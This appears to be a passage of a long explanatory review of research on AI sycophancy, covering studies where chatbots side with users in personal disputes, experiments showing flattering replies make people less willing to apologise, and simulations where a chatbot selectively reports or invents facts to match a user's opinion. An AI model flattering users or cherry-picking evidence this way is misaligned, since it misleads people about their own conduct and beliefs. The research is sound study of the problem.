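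The three newer models also gave much the same verdicts when given a neutral third-person account of the conflict. On Isley and colleagues' measure, where 0.5 means no tilt towards the user, they scored between 0.47 and 0.50, while Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56. If the newer models are too lenient, they seem to be lenient with everyone, not just the user.

A tougher test presents the same conflict from each person's side. In one example, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and in the reversed version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four models 1,000 such pairs and counted how often a model told both people they were not in the wrong. They tested each model in its consumer app and through its API, the connection developers use to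 build their own software.

| Model | Cleared both sides, API | Cleared both sides, app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Three of the four models told both sides of a dispute that they were not at fault roughly twice as often in the app, where most people use them, as through the API. DeepSeek did so less often in the app. Companies add their own instructions and other features to their apps, but Klem and Peters could not tell which of these caused the difference. Most researchers test models through the API, so published rates may understate the sycophancy that ordinary users encounter.

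Instructions can have a large effect. In a similar test, Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that GPT-5.4-mini cleared both sides in 25% of 1,591 pairs when it had no special instructions. Telling it to put accuracy before agreement lowered this only to 19%, while telling it to put agreement first raised it to 63%.

These results look worse than Isley and colleagues', perhaps because the reversed stories change how events are described as well as who narrates them. The teenager writes that the mother left to get drinks at a sports bar, while the mother describes a "much-needed night" with coworkers. A third-person retelling keeps the poster's version of the facts. Newer models' answers may therefore depend little on who is asking but still depend heavily on how that person tells the story. This is only a guess, because the two teams tested different models.

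Users can also sway a verdict by announcing their own. In *The Moral Cost of Agreement* (2026), Zhou, Littlejohn and colleagues gave three sizes of GPT-5.4 a set of 25 morally ambiguous stories about other people's conduct. The models rated each story from −5 (not acceptable) to +5 (acceptable), first without any opinion from the user and then with the user's own rating attached. The measure of sycophancy is how far the model moved towards the user:

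movement = |original rating − user's rating| − |new rating − user's rating|

For stories about care and harm, the largest model's average rating was −2.35. When the user rated the stories −5, the model's average fell by 1.44 points to −3.79. A user's strong disapproval had a statistically significant effect in three of the five moral domains for the largest model and in four for each of the smaller ones. Strong approval had no significant effect in any domain, even though most of the original ratings were negative and could have risen substantially.

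GPT-5.4 was thus easier to persuade to condemn someone than to excuse them. That could still favour a user who wants the other party in a quarrel condemned. But Zhou and colleagues used only five stories per domain and asked for numbers, not advice, so it's unclear how well the result applies to real conversations.

None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026. Anthropic says it halved sycophancy in relationship guidance between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but nobody has repeated the 2025 audit in full on current models.

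### Who decides what the right answer is?

All of these rates depend on a standard for when agreement is unwarranted. In the audit, the "consensus" on a Reddit post is the verdict in its most popular comment. Isley and colleagues showed 200 Americans some of these posts, choosing ones where both the top comment and an AI model had blamed the poster. In 27% of their judgements, the participants still said the poster was not in the wrong. They would probably have disagreed with the top comment more often on the audit's full set, which includes the posts on which Reddit and the models disagreed. Some of the audit's 51% is therefore probably ordinary moral disagreement. Cheng and colleagues report that their result holds when judgements from paid online crowdworkers replace Reddit's, but they acknowledge that their findings probably reflect American norms.

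Some researchers doubt that such questions have right answers. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) draws on posts from the same forum but treats them as typically having no single correct judgement. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) uses moral dilemmas in which each option is defensible, so an answer shows the model's priorities rather than whether it is correct. The doubt seems justified for many family quarrels but less so for leaving rubbish in a park.

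Everyone judging these disputes, including Reddit's readers, hears only one side. Klem and Peters regard clearing both sides as inconsistent, which is true only if somebody must be at fault. The teenager and the mother might both have behaved reasonably, and a model given each story separately might be right to clear each of them on the facts it has. But it should not sound certain. A good adviser would point out that the other person might describe the evening differently, or ask what they would say. Anthropic's definition of sycophancy includes overconfident verdicts on one-sided stories. A test that allows only two verdicts gives the model no chance to be cautious.

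Automatic graders also make errors. Klem and Peters also used GPT-4o to look for subtler behaviour, such as accepting the user's framing, and had two people check 100 of the replies. Where the two people agreed, they found that 30% of replies accepted the user's framing, while GPT-4o put the figure at 52%. For softened criticism, the figures were 20% and 39%. GPT-4o did better at identifying explicit endorsement in the 2025 audit, where its labels closely matched those of human annotators.

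Graders also tend to confuse kindness with flattery. One that Isley and colleagues tried marked a comment as validating the user because it said that the user's sister had a right to grieve, even though the comment was telling the user off. When the team rewrote human comments to be more considerate, 98% kept the same verdict, but their sycophancy scores rose sharply. People preferred the considerate versions, rating them 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, so training a model to lower its sycophancy scores might make its advice worse. *FIGS* (2026), a newer benchmark based on longer conversations, aims to avoid penalising empathy in this way.

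A model that condemned everybody would get a perfect score on a test made up only of people in the wrong. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) therefore also counts how often a model blames posters whom Reddit users had cleared. For general advice requests, its target is the human endorsement rate of 39%, rather than zero. This test is fairer, but 39% is not obviously the right target. The figure comes from columnists and popular Reddit comments, and readers may enjoy seeing a stranger told off more than they would value the same bluntness from their own adviser.

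## Does a flattering assistant make people less willing to apologise?

Cheng and colleagues followed their audit with three preregistered experiments on 2,405 people in the United States. Participants who received a flattering reply about a conflict felt more in the right and were less inclined to make amends than those who received a critical one. The difference was large when people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and smaller when they discussed one of their own.

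### Two experiments with imagined conflicts

The first two experiments used four stories adapted from r/AmITheAsshole. Reddit users had blamed the poster in each one, but GPT-4o's responses had not. One poster had told parents and siblings about a pregnancy during a family Christmas, three weeks after the brother's wife had a miscarriage. The brother told his wife, who cried for the rest of Christmas.

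Participants imagined that they were the poster and read either a flattering or a critical reply. The flattering reply said the poster had handled things "as cautiously as possible" and should not feel guilty. The critical reply called the poster's actions "poorly thought out" and inconsiderate. GPT-4o wrote both, taking the arguments for the critical reply from a human-written Reddit comment.

Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the story. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how right or wrong their behaviour had been and responded to three statements measuring repair intention. The researchers combined the responses to these three statements into one score.

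In the first experiment, with 804 people, some replies had the warm, chatty tone of a close friend and the rest were plainer. In the second, with 801 people, everyone read the plainer replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them and others that an AI had.

### A live chat about a real conflict

In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a past conflict of their own. Participants had to have experienced something "very similar" to one of four situations, such as going to an ex's art show without telling a partner, or leaving a sibling off the guest list for a party. About half of the 1,713 people recruited did not qualify. The researchers chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing anyone, and ambiguous ones so that people's views could change.

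Each participant had an eight-turn conversation with a modified version of GPT-4o. According to the prompts in Cheng and colleagues' preprint, the flattering version had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the critical version had instructions to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both versions also had instructions to be polite and empathetic, and not to suggest any action unless the user asked about one.

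The table shows how far the flattered group's average was above or below the criticised group's, in points on the seven-point scale and as a percentage of the criticised group's average.

| Experiment | Perceived rightness | Repair intention |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, varying the stated author | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
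| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

For the live chat, the 95% confidence interval is 0.81 to 1.26 points for perceived rightness and −0.75 to −0.22 for repair intention. Based on these intervals, Cohen's d is about 0.6 for rightness, a medium effect, and about 0.26 for repair, a small one. Talking to a flattering assistant therefore seems to change people's views of their own conduct more than their intention to make amends.

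Each group's average rating can be roughly estimated from the percentages. In all three experiments, flattered participants rated the rightness of their own behaviour a little above 5 out of 7. Criticised participants averaged about 3.3 and 3.6 for the imagined conflicts, but about 4.2 in the live chat about their own conflicts. The gap was narrower in the live chat because criticised participants rated their behaviour higher.

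This isn't very surprising, because people recalling a quarrel with a friend already have their own account of it, while those imagining a stranger's Christmas have only a short story and one reply to go on. Reddit users had also blamed the poster in all four stories, whereas the live chats concerned situations where either side could be reasonably argued, so the critical assistant's case was often weaker.

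Criticised participants averaged about 5 on repair intention in every experiment, while flattered participants averaged about 3.7 and 3.9 for imagined conflicts and 4.4 for real ones. People may be readier to make amends with an actual friend or partner than with a character in a story, even if they think they were right. The experiments differ in too many ways to show whether this explains the higher average for real conflicts.

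The live chat also has no outside verdict on who was at fault, so its results can't show whether the flattered participants were too easy on themselves or the criticised participants were too hard on themselves. In the imagined conflicts, Reddit users' judgement gives some reason to think the flattered participants were too easy on themselves.

### What people wrote to the other person

The messages to the other person are closer to real behaviour than a rating is. Of the participants who read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read a flattering one. Cheng and colleagues call this measure exploratory, meaning it was not one of their main planned tests.

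The recipient was an imaginary sister-in-law, so participants risked nothing by apologising. The instructions also asked them to explain why they were "in the right or in the wrong", so many messages probably repeated the verdict that the participant had just read and accepted. Even so, half of the flattered participants apologised or admitted fault after being told they had done nothing wrong.

### Trust, tone and labels

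Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were about 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. Where the team reported percentages for trust, participants rated the flattering assistant 6% to 8% higher for competence and 6% to 9% higher for integrity.

These preferences come from comparisons with an assistant that told people they were wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, instead started with an ordinary assistant, which already tended to favour the user, and instructed it to be more sycophantic. Their participants found this version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may prefer some flattery to being told they are wrong, but not want even more of it.

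Cheng and colleagues found that tone had no significant effect on how right people thought they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship. A plain "You're not in the wrong" had about the same effect as the same message opening with "Hey there". This supports the distinction between warmth and sycophancy, so making an assistant sound more formal would probably not help much. But the team tested tone only with a single reply to an imagined conflict. Warmth might matter more over weeks of conversation with the same assistant.

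Telling people that the reply came from an AI made no significant difference to these two outcomes either. Participants who believed a person had written the reply trusted it more and thought it was better, but the flattery influenced both groups to a similar degree. People can evidently think less of an adviser and still be swayed by it, particularly when it agrees with them.

A later experiment with live conversations supports this result. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed real conflicts with the same flattering version of GPT-4o. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on any of the measured outcomes. However, most people who talk to a chatbot for a study already know what it is, so they may have learned nothing new from the banner.

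### Does it matter that people think the assistant is objective?

Most people allow for the possibility that a friend who takes their side is just being kind. They have less reason to discount approval from an assistant they regard as a neutral judge. In the second experiment, flattery had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective, both in raising their belief that they were right and in lowering their intention to make amends.

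The researchers measured perceived objectivity but did not assign it at random, so cause and effect could be reversed. People who find a reply convincing are likely to call it objective for that reason. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to vary how objective the adviser seemed while keeping the reply the same.

The warning-label experiment comes close to doing this. Some participants saw a banner saying that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly lowered the assistant's perceived objectivity (d = −0.11), but did not reliably reduce participants' sense of being right or increase their intention to repair the relationship. Even if perceived objectivity matters, the effect of such a small change would probably be too small to detect.

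Participants rated the two versions of the assistant as equally objective, and their written comments after the live chat fit those ratings. Cheng and colleagues report in the preprint that 7% of those who talked to the flattering version described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% for the critical version. Both shares are small, but people who think an assistant is fair won't necessarily mention it.

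The team also looked for groups of people who were especially easy to influence. Controlling for age, gender, personality and familiarity with AI hardly changed the results. People with more positive attitudes towards AI were more affected in the first experiment, but not in the live chat. Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible. That may be right, but an experiment with 800 people is much better at detecting an average effect than differences between groups.

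### Does flattery hide the other person's side?

Cheng and colleagues suggest that flattering replies make users less willing to repair a conflict by keeping them focused on themselves. In the live chats, fewer than 10% of the flattering assistant's replies mentioned the other person's perspective, while the critical assistant's replies did so much more often. Someone whose partner is upset about the art show might be told at length that the visit was innocent, and never have to consider how it looked to their partner.

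This difference follows almost directly from the instructions, since an assistant told to argue that the user behaved badly will naturally talk about the person who got hurt. The verdict and the attention to the other person changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them affected the participants.

The pregnancy story gives some reason to doubt that attention is the whole explanation. Its flattering reply mentioned the sister-in-law's recent loss and described her distress as normal, but still cleared the poster of blame. The imagined conflicts also produced the largest effects. Being told they are "not in the wrong" may be enough to make some people less willing to apologise. A better test would include an assistant that takes the user's side while describing the other person's feelings in detail.

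Ibrahim and colleagues tested a version of this explanation in a preregistered study of 1,099 people. They asked whether discussing a conflict with a sycophantic assistant gives people a worse opinion of the other person. After one conversation, participants who had used the sycophantic assistant blamed the other person no more than those who had used a neutral one, and their perspective-taking was no worse.

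The same team also analysed the advice given in their three-week trial and found that the sycophantic assistant's advice was less prosocial and more self-focused than that of the neutral and challenging assistants. Together, the two results suggest that flattery changes the advice an assistant gives about a conflict, but that hearing such advice once does not necessarily make people less considerate of the other person.

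### Was it the flattery or the criticism?

The study of 1,099 people used a neutral assistant for comparison, not a critical one. If criticism produced most of the effects in the live chat, a comparison without criticism would show little effect.

The live-chat results don't show whether flattery raised people's ratings of their own behaviour or criticism lowered them, because the researchers took ratings only after the conversation and everyone talked to one of the two assistants. Flattered participants rated their behaviour at about 5.2 and criticised participants at about 4.2. Flattery accounts for the whole gap if people would have rated themselves 4.2 without an assistant, and criticism does if they would have rated themselves 5.2. A rating between the two would mean that both contributed.

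If the first is true, people come away from a flattering assistant with a worse view of the conflict than if they had never asked. If the second is true, the assistant does no harm but fails to give the help that a franker adviser would have given. Cheng and colleagues warn that uncritical affirmation may leave users worse off than if they had not sought advice. They may be right, but their experiments had no group that went without advice, so they could not test this.

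Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial offers a more direct test, because it included sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants. Participants with the sycophantic assistant felt more certain of their perspectives than those with the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those with the neutral one. We would expect this pattern if the difference came mainly from challenge lowering certainty. But in the team's separate study of single conversations, people got more "certainty", meaning confidence and clarity about what to do next, from a sycophantic assistant than from a neutral one (d = 0.39). So flattery seems to have some effect of its own, at least on how sure people feel about their next step.

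The outcomes measured, as well as the comparison, may explain why the results differ. Ibrahim and colleagues measured blame and perspective-taking, whereas Cheng and colleagues measured how right participants thought they were and their intention to repair the relationship, which could change even if blame and perspective-taking did not.

The study of 1,099 people could also have missed a small effect. If the team split participants evenly between two assistants, the study had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.17. It would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the live chat's on repair intention (about 0.26). But if only half of that effect came from flattery, the study would have had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting that half.

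If participants in the neutral group took the assistant's replies as quiet approval, the comparison would also understate the effect of flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues tried to prevent this by generating an ordinary reply and then removing any validating language. In another of their studies, people felt considerably more validated by the sycophantic assistant than by the neutral one (d = 0.73).

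The comparison probably explains a good part of the disagreement, but nobody has shown how much. To find out, an experiment would need to compare flattering, neutral and critical assistants with no assistant, and ask people in all four groups how right they think they were and whether they intend to repair the relationship.

Conlon and Schwardmann also criticise the lack of a no-assistant group, and included one in their own experiment. They gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and asked which way each person was leaning. Some then chatted with an assistant and others decided alone. The ordinary assistant gave 63% more arguments for the user's inclination than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using it than those who decided alone. With a more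 sycophantic version, this effect largely disappeared, but people did not end up significantly further apart than those who decided alone.

Flattery in these tasks made advice less useful, but not worse than no advice. It's unclear whether the same holds for personal conflicts. An assistant can supply useful facts about investing, but it has only the user's account of a quarrel. The ordinary assistant could also raise objections, while Cheng and colleagues' version was instructed to treat the user as justified throughout.

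The flattering assistant was a reasonable stand-in for products available in 2025. When the team gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the earlier parts of the live conversations and asked for the next reply, both endorsed users' actions roughly as often as the flattering assistant did, although they could see the earlier replies and may have imitated them. The critical assistant was less like those products, so the difference between the two assistants' effects is a poor guide to how much users would gain from a more balanced one.

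### The critique in *Science*

*Science* published a letter about the study on July 16, 2026, with a reply from the team. In the letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepts that the experiments establish a causal link between flattering replies and people's willingness to put things right. Meng's main doubt, as quoted by Simanaitis (2026) in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, is that the human standard of comparison, popular online comments and expert advice, may not resemble the way people talk to those they know. Meng adds that people flatter each other too.

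In its reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* (2026), the team concedes that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same assistant as an adviser, a neutral outsider and an editor. It defends using people with no stake in the conflict as the baseline, arguing that users often expect an assistant to be neutral. The team considers it an open question whether close friends would side with the user more or less often than people on Reddit do.

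Meng's objection applies mainly to the audit. If friends flatter as much as assistants do, assistants are less unusual than the audit suggests. But the experiments compared one AI reply with another, so the gap between the two groups would remain. The objection affects the experiments only through the four imagined conflicts, where Reddit's verdict is the reason to think the poster ought to apologise.

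The exchange also covered which part of a sycophantic reply has the effect. Cheng and colleagues, according to Simanaitis, agreed that researchers need to separate factors such as emotional validation and perceived authority, and pointed to their finding that a warm tone made no difference. But an assistant can write "your feelings make complete sense" in a formal tone, so this finding is weak evidence about whether emotional validation matters.

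No independent team appears to have repeated the live-chat experiment. The warning-label study reused the experiment's design and flattering prompt with a much larger sample, and found that labels do little to change the outcome. Because every participant talked to the flattering assistant, the study cannot confirm that flattery caused that outcome.

### From intentions to apologies

Participants in all three experiments were English speakers in the United States, with an average age of about 38, so the results may not apply where social norms differ. For example, people who apologise mainly to restore harmony might still apologise even if an assistant had told them they were right.

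Even for Americans, the measure of repair intention doesn't show whether people would actually apologise. The questionnaire's statement about apologising, "I should apologize for what happened", measures a sense of duty more than a plan. Some people who agree with it will never apologise, and others will apologise to keep the peace while privately believing that they did nothing wrong. The measure also combines this statement with others about improving the situation and changing oneself, which makes it hard to tell which of the three changed most. In the live chat, the conflict was already in the past, and some participants may have apologised long before the study.

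Participants answered straight after a single conversation with the assistant. In ordinary life, they might change their minds after a night's sleep, or after a sister told them they had behaved badly. They might also take the sister's objection back to the assistant and receive more reassurance. The researchers told everyone at the end that the assistant's stance had been part of the experiment. This was right for the participants, but it would have made it difficult to find out later how long the effect lasts or whether participants apologised less to their friends.

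## Does agreement from an assistant stop people testing their beliefs?

People who become more confident that they were right in a quarrel after talking to a chatbot may be justified. Another person's agreement is often a good reason to be more confident, and even to stop checking. Agreement misleads people when they treat it as evidence even though they would have received it whether or not they were right.

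### What is an endorsement worth?

Suppose a user is 60% sure of having been right in a dispute and asks an honest adviser. The adviser says "you were right" 80% of the time when that is true and 20% of the time when it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the user's new odds of being right:

odds after = odds before × P(endorsement if right) / P(endorsement if wrong)

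The odds start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. One endorsement multiplies them by 80/20, or 4, which raises the odds to 6 and confidence to 86%. Three independent endorsements multiply the starting odds by 64, which raises them to 96 and confidence to 99%. An adviser who endorses everyone multiplies the odds by 1, so the user should stay at 60% however many times they ask.

| Adviser | Endorses if user is right | Endorses if user is wrong | Confidence after one endorsement | After three independent ones |
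|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% | 20% | 86% | 99% |
| Flatters half the time, otherwise honest | 90% | 60% | 69% | 84% |
| Endorses everyone | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% |

If an adviser endorses everyone and a user believes it is honest, the user will be 99% sure of being right after three endorsements. About 40 in 100 such users will be wrong. Asking the same assistant three times also doesn't provide three independent opinions, because each answer is based on the same one-sided account.

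By contrast, a user should take criticism from an adviser who flatters half the time as seriously as criticism from an honest one. The honest adviser says "you were wrong" to 80% of people who were wrong and 20% of people who were right, a ratio of four to one. The adviser who flatters half the time says it to 40% and 10%, which is the same ratio.

### A simulated user who reasons perfectly

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether a sycophantic chatbot could mislead even a user who always applies Bayes' rule correctly. The team, most of whom work at MIT, simulated conversations about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulation, let's say, they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

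1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks at two facts, such as the day's headlines. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. If it is being impartial, it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. If it is being sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just stated, and makes something up if necessary.
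4. The user updates their belief, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

The users began undecided and talked for 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic, ran 10,000 conversations at each level, and counted the users who at some point became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. Each report multiplied the odds of the answer it supported by 1.5, so a user reached 99% after hearing 12 more reports for the false answer than for the true one.

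Users hardly ever became sure of a falsehood with an impartial chatbot. This was already significantly more common when 10% of replies were sycophantic, and when all of them were, it happened to half of the users. A user who happens to lean towards the false answer will state it more often, hear more support for it, and then lean further, even though the chatbot never tries to persuade anyone of a particular answer.

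Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled fewer users than a sycophantic chatbot that departed from impartiality equally often. When the sycophantic chatbot could report only true facts, it misled fewer users but still misled some. A chatbot can do this by choosing which facts to report. For example, if one headline reports a study that clears vaccines and another reports a child's severe allergic reaction, it can tell a worried user about the child and leave out the study.

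Warning users reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The team simulated informed users, who know exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies and work out from the conversation how sycophantic this one is. They went wrong much less often than uninformed users at every level of sycophancy. But when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, they still went wrong significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the flattery became obvious and users stopped trusting it. If the chatbot reported only true facts, its bias was harder to notice, and the risk kept rising with sycophancy.

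The paper's title slightly overstates these results, because the users who went badly wrong reasoned ideally but started from a false assumption about the chatbot. Somebody who reasons perfectly from correct assumptions is right at least 99% of the time when they are 99% sure. The share of informed users who end up falsely certain therefore can't be much above 1%, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they thought possible. Chandra and colleagues accept that some of the remaining increases are small, but note that even 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

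Real users are likely to do worse than the simulation's informed users, because nobody can tell them exactly how their chatbot picks its replies. In the warning-label experiment described earlier, a banner about flattery did not reliably change how right people felt. Chandra and colleagues report that Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks continued to spiral even after they began to suspect their chatbots of flattering them.

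The simulated users, however, have no source of information except the chatbot, while most real people can ask a doctor or read a newspaper. The team's rough estimate that 50–70% of real replies are sycophantic also looks too high. It comes from a study by Fanous and colleagues, who put the rate at 58%. Iyer (2025) explains in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that this figure includes cases in which the user was right and the model corrected its answer. Batista and Griffiths (2026) report in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that the models in that study switched from a correct to an incorrect answer in 14.7% of cases.

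### Do people allow for flattery?

Some people seem to stop testing their beliefs when an assistant agrees with them. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers before announcing their results, and 82% expected a sycophantic assistant to push people further in the direction they already leaned. But in the experiment described earlier, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together.

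Their explanation starts, like the worked example, from the idea that users who expect an assistant to favour their side can discount its support and still learn from the rest of what it says. Of the considerations the ordinary assistant raised, 38% went against the user's inclination, which gave users something to learn from. In tasks with a correct answer, talking to it improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Instructing the assistant to be more sycophantic lowered the share of opposing considerations to 23%, and most of the convergence disappeared, perhaps because people had allowed only for the usual amount of flattery.

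People who used AI at least weekly also converged more than those who used it less. Experience may teach users to discount flattery, or frequent users may be better at getting useful information out of an assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann did not measure how much flattery their participants expected, so they did not test the discounting explanation directly.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the simulation. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the average effect of conversations lasting about three minutes, while Chandra and colleagues counted rare disasters over 100 rounds. An assistant could slightly improve most people's judgement and make a few people's much worse.

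### Guessing a rule with an agreeable partner

Testing a belief means looking for cases where it might fail, and people are not very good at this even without AI. In a 1960 study, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who suspected "increasing even numbers" would typically propose 8-10-12 and learn little from hearing that it was correct, because it fits both rules.

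Batista and Griffiths adapted this task for 557 people and changed the rule to require three even numbers. Participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The assistant, a version of GPT-5.1, then showed them another triple, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The researchers varied how the assistant chose the triples.

| How the assistant chose triples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
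|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary assistant was about as unhelpful as one told to confirm people's guesses. Its users became slightly more confident, although 94% of them were wrong. People who saw random triples found the rule five times as often, and those who didn't find it at least learned that their guess was doubtful.

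The assistants could produce this result without saying anything false. If somebody guesses "even numbers going up by 2" and the assistant shows them 8-10-12, the triple does follow the hidden rule. If the assistant had picked it at random from all even triples, it would have been strong evidence for the guess, because few such triples go up by exactly 2. But the assistant picked it because of the guess, so it is no evidence for the guess. Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that if every new example comes from the user's own hypothesis and the user doesn't know this, the share of people holding each hypothesis stays the same on average, while each person grows surer of their own.

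Praise seems to matter less than the choice of examples. A fifth group used an assistant instructed to validate participants enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but not told which triples to show. Of these participants, 11.8% found the rule, twice the rate for the ordinary assistant, though with such low rates the gap may be chance.

The table also shows a difference in discovery between triples that fitted people's guesses and triples that contradicted them, but it was not statistically significant. Contradiction may have helped so little because a triple such as 2-8-14 rules out "going up by 2" but still goes up in equal steps, which invites another narrow guess. More people dropped out of the random group than the others, probably out of frustration. These dropouts are unlikely to explain the result, because even if a quarter of the group had left and all of them would have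 failed, its discovery rate would still have been about 22%.

Testing a guess in a five-minute number puzzle is very different from testing a belief about one's marriage or politics. People have more evidence about their own lives, but they also care more about the answer. An assistant should give fitting examples when a user asks it to illustrate an idea, but here it was wrong to illustrate a guess that the user needed to test.

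### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version that validated their views, others with one that challenged them or one that had no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare with GPT-5, and the third added Claude and Gemini.

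According to Iyer, the validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points, while the challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. These effects are small and come from a single conversation. The ordinary GPT-4o did not significantly increase extremity, which is somewhat reassuring about everyday use. In the same experiments, people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

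The third experiment tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Chatbots that offered facts moved people's attitudes toward the side the chatbot argued for. When chatbots offered no facts, whether they validated people or disagreed with them made no difference to how extreme people's attitudes were, although people enjoyed validation more. Similarly, Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did. Together with the number puzzle, this suggests that one-sided evidence does more than compliments to stop people testing their beliefs, so an assistant that doesn't compliment its users could still mislead them.

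Participants also regarded the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. But they would have had good reason to discount the facts that supported their views, because somebody had selected those too.

Naveed and Fain found less effect on opinions when they compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, one was mildly sycophantic, one was strongly sycophantic, and the ordinary version had no special instructions. In tests where a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version still gave the right answer in 82% of cases, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one.

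Two hundred people then talked to one of these versions about three policies: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. People changed their opinion rating in 36% to 39% of discussions, whichever version they talked to. Their confidence also rose by an average of about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between versions.

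Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% of those with the ordinary version. This result is tentative because the overall test for differences in how often confidence fell narrowly missed significance after Naveed and Fain corrected for testing many outcomes. Confidence also fell in 9.7% of discussions with the strongly sycophantic version, which is hard to explain if flattery simply makes people surer of themselves.

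With only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed effects as small as the ones Rathje and colleagues found. The ordinary version was also fairly sycophantic to begin with, agreeing with users' stated views in 72% of cases on one test, so making it more sycophantic may have changed little. People did notice the accuracy-first version, rating it 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one.

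In a separate experiment, 198 people wrote two emails, such as a complaint about noisy neighbours, and revised them using the assistant's feedback. Those using the accuracy-first version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those using the mildly sycophantic version. The final emails were equally good. The task may have been too easy to show a benefit from franker criticism, since most adults can write a competent complaint.

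### Can a chatbot correct a false belief?

A chatbot's ability to supply relevant facts on demand can also make it good at changing minds. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, people rated their confidence in a conspiracy theory, debated the theory with a chatbot, then rated their confidence again. Their belief fell, even though they saw the chatbot as an AI. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a 2024 *Science* paper by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with AI durably reduced conspiracy beliefs.

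This depends on people being willing to listen. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment on correcting misconceptions. People who came to see the chatbot as politically biased found it less persuasive (d = −0.31) and were less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions (d = −0.20). Rathje and colleagues found that a chatbot is more likely to seem biased when it disagrees, so the people most in need of correction may be the quickest to dismiss it.

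The researchers in these experiments also chose to have the chatbot argue back. Ordinary users have to ask for that, and Rathje and colleagues' participants consistently preferred the chatbot that agreed with them. The same assistant can correct or strengthen a misconception, depending on whether the user asks for the best evidence against it or for help arguing for it.

### When the assistant does the thinking

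Assistants might also weaken people's judgement through cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to a tool, as when someone asks an assistant to write an essay instead of working out what they think. This could happen without flattery, since even a blunt assistant that is always right could leave its users out of practice. Sycophancy, by contrast, can mislead people even when they are thinking hard. Batista and Griffiths' participants came up with every guess themselves, so offloading can't explain why they failed.

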